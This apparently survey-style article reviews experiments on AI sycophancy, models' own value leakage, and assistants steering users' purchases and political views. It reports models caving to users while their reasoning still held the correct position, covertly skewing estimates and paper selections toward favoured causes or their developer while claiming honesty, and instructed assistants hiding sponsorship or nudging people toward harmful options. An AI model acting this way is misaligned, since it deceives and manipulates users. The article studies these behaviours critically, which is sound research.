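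Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. These figures may overstate the effect of emotional appeals, because the simulated user chose its tactics as it went along and may have turned to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. In most collapses where the researchers could read the model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the twelfth turn, although its reasoning described agreement as a lie and contained a plan for a correction that never appeared in the reply.

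*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more ordinary conversations than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. The simulated user sends five messages. In the running example, a team lead wants help drafting a complaint about a colleague who missed a deadline, and suspects without evidence that the delay was deliberate. The assistant fails if it accepts this merely because the user insists, or if it refuses to change its view after the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

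In 390 scenarios testing for sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were severe. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers drafted each scenario twice and preferred the version on which a DeepSeek model failed. Some 94% of failures came after the first reply. Each conversation had five replies, so 80% would have come after the first if failures were spread evenly. Failures were therefore more common in later replies, but by less than the 94% suggests.

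Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, and cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate to 7%. But Gemini's replies became colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, it ignored, distorted or dismissed what the user had shared in 42% of cases, up from 5.5%. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth reduced its sycophancy to 25% without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, instructions that users of a finished product rarely see can make the same model far more or less sycophantic.

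### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared conversations in which the model praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update.

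This is the best-documented case of approval signals making a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much those signals contributed. But the case shows that user ratings and a trial with real users can both favour a model that its maker has to withdraw within days.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 on an internal test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. Many users still objected to losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) mention users' attachment to GPT-4o in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, along with lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that included a teenager's suicide. The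 *FIGS* results suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared, since GPT-6 Astra had one of the lowest failure rates and still failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

Yang and colleagues also question whether sycophancy usually begins with training for approval. They tested three open models after each of three successive training stages: predicting text, learning from example requests and replies, and learning from preferences between replies. By the end of the second stage, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

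The earlier account of approval training is therefore incomplete, at least for these models. However, they are small and learned from published datasets rather than ongoing ratings from ChatGPT's users. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can learn sycophancy from examples and become more sycophantic when its developer rewards it for popularity.

### Preferences that come from the model

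An assistant can also lean toward something the user never asked for. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's own values affect an answer that should not depend on them. They use "values" to mean general preferences, such as favouring good causes or the model's developer, and infer them from the model's statements or behaviour.

In one test, the user wants the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will send a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. In the matching prompt, the causes are the other way round. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. They define

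$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that nine in ten estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Gemini's reasoning often admitted to the adjustment. Claude models tended to revise their figures until they reached the good side, while insisting in their reasoning that the estimate was honest.

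Another test comes close to the bookkeeper's situation. A research engineer has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper describes how employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also somewhat more favourable to leaving the current job when Anthropic was hiring. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini had a slight bias against Google.

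Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 did so in 55% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but even with a warning, the engineer would not know which papers were missing. Selection alone can mislead, as it did with the truthful but sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The engineer could check every paper in the reply and still miss the bias, which shows only when someone compares many replies to both versions of the question.

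When users asked the models to pick one of two weekend activities at random, GPT-5.5 also tended to choose whichever it had rated higher in a separate conversation, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and its choices. Giving it a clock as a source of random digits reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which digits would count for which activity. A coin-flip tool reduced it to 0.14.

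These scores do not rank the models by honesty, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes those models look worse, and because a low score may only mean that a model has weaker preferences. Many of the biases were small. The instructions Anthropic uses in its Claude app greatly reduced the donation bias in many cases, so the app's users may encounter less of it than the tests suggest.

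### Eliciting a preference and helping to form one

To serve a user's preferences rather than its own, an assistant has to find out what the user prefers. Asking is enough if the user already knows, as when someone buying hiking boots can state a size and a budget. But a beginner who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, has no preference about it yet, so the assistant must first explain that deeper tread suits rougher ground. For matters of taste, it may help more to show the user a few boots and let them react.

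In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested this idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test with simulated shoppers based on real purchase and rating histories for clothes, films and books. The target is an item the real person bought or rated highly. The simulated shopper starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that point to this item. It becomes aware of another when the assistant asks about, shows or explains a feature in the way that feature requires. After up to five turns, the assistant recommends five items, and the shopper chooses one using only the preferences it is aware of by then.

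Models did best with clothes, but even there none developed more than 54% of a shopper's preferences on average or led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time. For books, the highest figures were 38% and 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the preferences in advance, but only 28% of the time when it had to develop them in conversation, so searching was not the main difficulty.

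The models mostly asked questions. The typical conversation contained six to ten questions and no explanations, even though the instructions summarised the theory. GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something already stated in one in five of its questions. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones, the share of preferences that GPT-4.1 mini developed rose from 44% to 61%, and correct choices rose from 36% to 46%. All five models tested now have successors, which may do better.

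CoShop cannot show whether an assistant has helped shoppers understand their needs or instilled preferences that don't fit those needs. Its shoppers have a correct answer fixed in advance, so whatever they learn brings them closer to it. A real beginner who hears a lot about tread may come to care about it more than their planned walks justify, and may buy more expensive boots as a result. An assistant has more opportunity to influence people's choices when it helps them form preferences than when it asks about preferences they already have.

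*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether assistants leave users in charge. Its 3,000 single-message tests, run on 25 models, covered six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and encouraging learning. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation.

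That last result depends on a debatable definition of value manipulation. In the test, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit, such as money. An assistant loses points for steering the user toward the money, although a sensible friend might do the same.

Another test concerns decisions like the bookkeeper's. The user asks the assistant to make an important life choice, promises to act on the answer and cites stress or some other reason for not deciding alone. The assistant scores well if it returns the decision to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of this behaviour, which would show whether people then think the matter over or ask a more compliant chatbot.

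## Experiments on which option people pick

In most randomised experiments on choice, the researchers told the assistant which option to promote. The results show how far a company could deliberately push its users, but not how much ordinary assistants steer people, which researchers have studied far less.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 American e-book readers choose a free book from a catalogue of about 5,500 popular titles. Their software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored. The sponsored books should therefore have suited readers as well as the others did, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

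Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** a search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- **Chat with placement:** an assistant answered requests with a row of five books, the sponsored one first, each with its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the assistant showed the same kind of row but wrote the descriptions itself. It had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
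- **Labelled persuasion:** the assistant still pushed the sponsored book, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

The chats ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

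| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

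Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference when the assistant only put sponsored books first, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade users added another 34 points.

Placement probably had so little effect because readers could compare all five books, each with a neutral description. In Banchio and colleagues' model, by contrast, the order of suggestions can decide the outcome because the user knows only the average value of the alternatives. The bookshop experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant would have little influence if it recommended a single book or left out good ones.

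### What the persuading models wrote

Salvi and colleagues had three newer models code every book description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three found it. Nearly all descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives or emotional language, a rate 96 percentage points higher than for other books. Attempts to link the book to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common for sponsored books, while demonstrably false claims, such as an invented award, were only 3 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

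The models also described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. These two tactics were the best predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book, ahead of appeals to the reader's tastes. An assistant can steer a reader toward one novel by mentioning flaws in the others, even real ones, such as a slow start.

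This does not prove that disparagement works better than praise. The models chose their tactics during the conversation, so some readers may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade. Praise was so common that the analysis could hardly measure its effect.

When the models had to hide their intent, their descriptions became more even. Sponsored books got only 29 extra words, and the difference in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Concealment removed about 60% of persuasion's gain over placement, but the share of sponsored choices stayed well above the 26.8% achieved with placement.

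### The label and the warning

With the label and warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three, so they did not randomise people between labelled and unlabelled persuasion at the same time. Still, more than half of the people who were warned chose a sponsored book, twice the share in the chat with placement alone.

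One likely reason is that the models used almost the same sales tactics with the label as without it. They occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. A reader could see that someone had paid to promote a book without realising that the payment also explained the lukewarm descriptions of the other four.

### What the readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system seemed to favour. The detection score in the table is the share of these books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

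Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group noticed any bias, so asking users whether an assistant has steered them would miss most cases. Those who did notice were usually right, since 80% of the books they flagged were sponsored. In the search group, 24% of the books flagged by people who reported bias were sponsored, which is little better than guessing.

The labelled group's score of 35.1% is harder to interpret, because some participants may have seen the labels but not thought of a disclosed sponsorship as bias. The score therefore does not show that two thirds of them overlooked the labels.

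### A book or a dollar

To find out how much people valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues let them exchange the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers infer that persuasion created genuine conviction, because otherwise people would have given up books they did not want.

But in every group more than 60% gave up the book for a dollar, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40. In a pilot study, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Steered readers were no less attached to their books than the others, but most participants, steered or not, evidently did not care much about theirs. A choice that someone would give up for a dollar is probably easier to influence than the bookkeeper's decision about her job.

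The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat with placement, and hardly changed in the search group. So in the ordinary persuasion group, about one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their minds. The proportion may have been higher among those who had picked a sponsored book, since the others had less reason to reconsider.

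The drop was just as large in the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship all along. That supports the idea that people don't learn from a label how thoroughly an assistant is working for the sponsor.

Real shoppers could be harder to steer than these readers because they spend their own money and can look up reviews elsewhere, whereas the researchers asked participants not to search the web. But steering could also be easier outside the experiment, because a real advertiser would promote a book to the people most likely to enjoy it instead of leaving the match to chance.

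### Earlier evidence from two products

A simpler 2024 experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had already shown that this kind of steering was possible. Participants discussed two products with a GPT-4 assistant and then made a hypothetical purchase. The researchers varied which product the assistant promoted and told it not to lie.

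About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. This figure compares steering toward one product with steering toward the other. If both directions worked equally well, the shift compared with a neutral assistant would be about 18 points. The 36% figure is not directly comparable to the 34 points in the bookshop because the two measure different things.

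In this experiment 61% of participants noticed the attempt to influence them, far more than in the bookshop study. Favouritism may be easier to spot when there are only two products, and the researchers asked about attempts to influence the choice, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked about bias. Noticing gave only partial protection, because the assistant still had a significant effect on participants who noticed.

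### Hidden aims and harmful options

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an assistant could also move people toward options that would hurt them, unlike a promoted book, which may be as good as any other. They assigned 233 participants to decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each participant played a user with a prewritten request, such as finding a fitness tracker within a budget or dealing with criticism at work.

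Every request came with one good option and three harmful ones. A shopper could choose a suitable tracker, a probable scam, a model that cost too much or one that needed an expensive subscription. For emotional problems, the good option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, to vent without reflecting or to blame oneself. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

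All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and were given the participant's results on a short personality test. One was instructed to serve the user. Another had a secret target among the harmful options and earned 100 points if the participant chose it, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

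| Change in the participant's top-rated option | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money, 62.3% with a hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. The effect is large in both sets of figures.

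The list of tactics made no measurable difference to these shifts. A goal alone was apparently enough for GPT-4o, much as the models in the bookshop used sales techniques that weren't in their instructions. A company would therefore need only a paragraph of instructions, and little expertise in psychology, to manipulate its customers.

The percentages overstate how much people's views changed. A move from one harmful option to another also counted as a shift to a harmful option, and a small change in the ratings could change which option ranked first. In the money scenarios, the secret target's average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0 when the assistant had a hidden aim, and from 5.5 to 5.7 with the neutral assistant. The good option's average rating fell from 6.4 to 5.8 when the assistant had a hidden aim, and rose from 6.2 to 7.2 with the neutral assistant.

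Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may explain some of the harmful shifts that occurred even with the neutral assistant. But the experiment had no control group that skipped the chat. Some people would have changed their ratings anyway, so the 28.3% does not measure harm from ordinary advice.

Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, depending on the version and the type of decision. In written comments on the money scenarios, 13% of those whose assistant had a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, both figures were below 10%. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without writing it down.

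### Wording, defaults and a tiring conversation

An assistant can also influence a choice without arguing for anything, as Pilli and Nallur's scripted chatbot did. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) gives detailed results for the 1,100 participants whose problems tested for status quo bias.

One problem was how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When the chatbot presented two possible splits neutrally, 23% of people chose to give 60% to cars. This rose to 51% when the existing split was 60–40, and fell to 14% when it was even. In a choice between two academic jobs, 70% preferred the more prestigious college if they already worked there, compared with 53% if they worked at the other college. A third problem, about investments, showed no effect.

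The 28-point rise in the budget problem came from one detail about the current situation and was not much smaller than the effect of persuasion in the bookshop. But few participants probably had firm views on a highway budget, and their answers had no consequences.

Participants who first had a demanding conversation, such as the comparison of musicians, reported much more mental effort than those who answered easy questions. Yet status quo bias was practically the same in both groups. After the demanding conversation, for example, 47% chose the 60–40 budget when it was the status quo and 16% when it was not.

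The results on framing, from another 548 people, look different at first. The framing effect rose from 0.21 after the easy conversation to 0.73 after the hard one in a version of a classic problem about a disease outbreak, and from 0.23 to 0.57 in a choice between public transport and a car, with or without a reminder about the environment. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the third problem, a choice of restaurant, the effect shrank, but not significantly.

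Pilli and Nallur conclude that the demanding conversation strengthened the first two effects. However, each of these figures comes from only about 90 people, and the paper's margins of error appear to be half as wide as they should be. For the budget problem after the easy conversation, the paper gives a range of 0.60 to 0.96, whereas the companion paper gives 0.43 to 1.15 for the same participants. With margins twice as wide, both increases could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether a demanding conversation makes people easier to steer.

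### Steering that nobody requested

An assistant that summarises product reviews can influence shoppers even if nobody has told it to sell anything. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries written by a language model. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

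The university's headline result is that customers are "32% more likely" to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes readers of the summaries about 60% more likely to say they would buy. This does not mean that review summaries generally raise sales by anything like that amount, because the researchers picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone of the review, for instance from negative to positive.

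Such reversals are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, compared 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics with summaries by four models. Only about 1% to 2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral. For three of the four models, changes in the product's favour were about as frequent as changes against it, so their summaries mostly made opinions more neutral. The fourth, a small model called Phi-3-mini, made products look worse much more often than better.

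Summaries can also distort a review by focusing on its beginning. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) found this in about 10% of summaries. A shopper might then read that a headset sounds good but miss the complaint at the end of the review that it broke after a month.

All of these figures come from older or fairly small models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, and current assistants may summarise more faithfully. The experiment is still evidence that a summary's tone affects what people say they would buy. Even if distortions are harmless on average, an inaccurate summary can mislead the person who reads it.

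The bookshop experiment provides some evidence about newer models. In the chat with placement, the models had instructions to ignore which books were sponsored, and their language did not favour those books, so the heavy promotion in the other groups came from the instructions. Models also have leanings that nobody requested. For example, Claude Fable 5 selected research papers unevenly for an engineer with an offer from Anthropic. However, none of the experiments on choice tested whether such leanings change what people decide.

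### Advertising in assistants

Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Amazon, eBay and Walmart have built their own shopping assistants.

Microsoft had started to label advertisements in its search chatbot by 2024. In April 2026, Salvi and colleagues wrote that major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, citing Google's advertisements in AI summaries of search results and Meta's plans. By then, OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort."

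Whether payment can change the assistant's reply matters more than where an advertisement appears. OpenAI puts labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. If advertisers don't influence those answers, the arrangement resembles the chat with placement, where sponsorship had little effect. If payment also influenced how ChatGPT described the alternatives, the arrangement would resemble labelled persuasion, where more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book.

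Users cannot tell these cases apart by reading a single answer. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing the system is difficult without access to its objectives and logs.

Money can also influence answers without any advertisement. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiment give the example of OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which was meant to direct ChatGPT users looking for news to the publisher's outlets. They warn that such an arrangement could favour some news sources over others even if its purpose is to improve the service. A retailer with its own assistant has a similar incentive to favour the products that earn it more.

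## Experiments on opinions and reasoning

A company that can make its assistant favour certain products or news sources can also make it favour one side of a political question. To find out how this affects users' views, researchers have given assistants a political leaning and compared people's views before and after talking to them.

### Assistants with a hidden political leaning

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 whose hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants had to send three to twenty messages per task and sent five on average. They learned only afterwards that their assistant might have been biased.

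The first task dealt with obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. People mostly used the assistant like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger move toward the conservative side, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. The liberal assistant moved members of both parties toward the liberal side. Republicans who talked to the conservative assistant did not clearly move further than those who talked to the neutral one, probably because most of them already agreed with it.

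On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative assistant reduced support in both parties, but the liberal assistant had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved both parties in the liberal direction. An assistant can therefore shift opinion without being told to lean either way, perhaps because a plain explanation of an unfamiliar law makes it sound sensible. The experiment had no control group that skipped the chat, so we can't tell how much of that shift came from the conversation.

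In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, received the assistant's feedback, discussed it and then decided. Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal assistant moved about the same share in the opposite direction.

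About 54% of the people given a biased assistant recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them, though with such small groups they could have missed a modest benefit. People who said they knew more about AI than most were swayed less in some comparisons, but the difference was clear only for Democrats on conservative topics and borderline for two of the budget categories. The researchers suggest AI education as a remedy, but these results are weak evidence for it, since participants rated their own knowledge and those who rated it highly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

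Few people have firm views on covenant marriage, so opinions on it were probably easier to change. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots persuade moderates more readily and that people with extreme views may hold to them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. That finding comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations.

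### Biased suggestions while writing

People can also encounter bias while writing down their views. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. People wrote a short essay in an editor that suggested how to continue, and could press Tab to accept a suggestion. This resembles a dialogue in that the suggestions depend on what the person has just typed, but the writer asks nothing and gets no reply.

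In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, and the AI's suggestions favoured them. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest to begin with.

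The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the participants who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced."

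A warning did reduce an assistant's influence in a conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their party. Such an accusation may give people a reason to distrust everything the assistant writes, whereas a general note about bias leaves them to work out which phrases it affects. But the assistant in this experiment was instructed to be truthful and was defending the expert consensus, so distrust also made people less likely to correct their mistakes.

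### What makes an assistant persuasive

The largest set of experiments compares many ways of making an assistant more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved people about 10.5 points further than no persuasion did, and a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6.9 points further.

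| Change to the assistant | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing it to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The training for persuasion in the table used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The assistant drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Personalisation, which never added more than a point, meant giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some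 versions details such as age and political party.

Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also increased the number of factual claims they made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect between all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' training. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

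Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but instructing GPT-4o to provide information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. OpenAI's March 2025 version of the model was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a Llama model to make things up did not increase its persuasiveness. That was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

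Since a model that makes more claims also writes more, the link between claims and persuasion does not prove that the claims were the cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching, which reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. Limiting the AI to human length and speed removed that lead entirely. However, shorter replies contain less of everything, not only fewer facts, so this result does not isolate the effect of the claims either.

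Instructions to supply facts make only some models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models at Yale on 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Some models were simply told to persuade, and others received Hackenburg and Tappin's instructions to supply facts. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the assistant's side.

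| Model | Date | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

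Chen and colleagues conclude that the instructions help Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, because OpenAI's models lost several points in both experiments, while the gains for Claude and Grok are well within the margins of error. Chen and colleagues tested newer models than Hackenburg and Tappin did, but on only two issues instead of 707. Americans may have already heard most of the facts about the minimum wage.

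GPT-5 with plain instructions stood out for suggesting actions, such as signing a petition, and people who received such suggestions changed their views more on average. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes. However, an assistant is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

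### Reasons, selection and framing

An assistant can change someone's mind by offering a reason, meaning a relevant consideration that the person can check or rebut. It can also do so by selecting what information to present and how to frame it. Most replies do both, so the two are hard to separate.

Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the conversations about the city budget. The liberal, conservative and neutral assistants used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but their framing differed. The conservative assistant emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized education and a more equitable society. All of these concerns are relevant to a mayor's decisions, so if participants chose badly, it was because they heard mainly about half of them.

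Someone who reads 25 claims for one side of an issue in nine minutes can check hardly any of them, and no one presents the other side. Even true claims can therefore mislead, although giving people many facts looks like persuading them with reasons.

The autocomplete experiments offer a cleaner comparison because the group given the list also read the AI's arguments. If the arguments alone had changed people's minds, the list should have worked about as well as the suggestions, unless people read it less carefully. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or inferred their attitudes from it. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. Mor Naaman, another member of the team, now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

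Some dialogues aim to change how people hold their opinions rather than which opinions they hold. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0.8 is large.

### Influence in both directions

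Most of these experiments measured only the person's opinion, but *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues) also measured the assistant's. The researchers recruited 266 people to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. Others did the same, but the assistant also had personal information about them. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web. Afterwards, the researchers had the model rate its own agreement with the proposal in light of the conversation.

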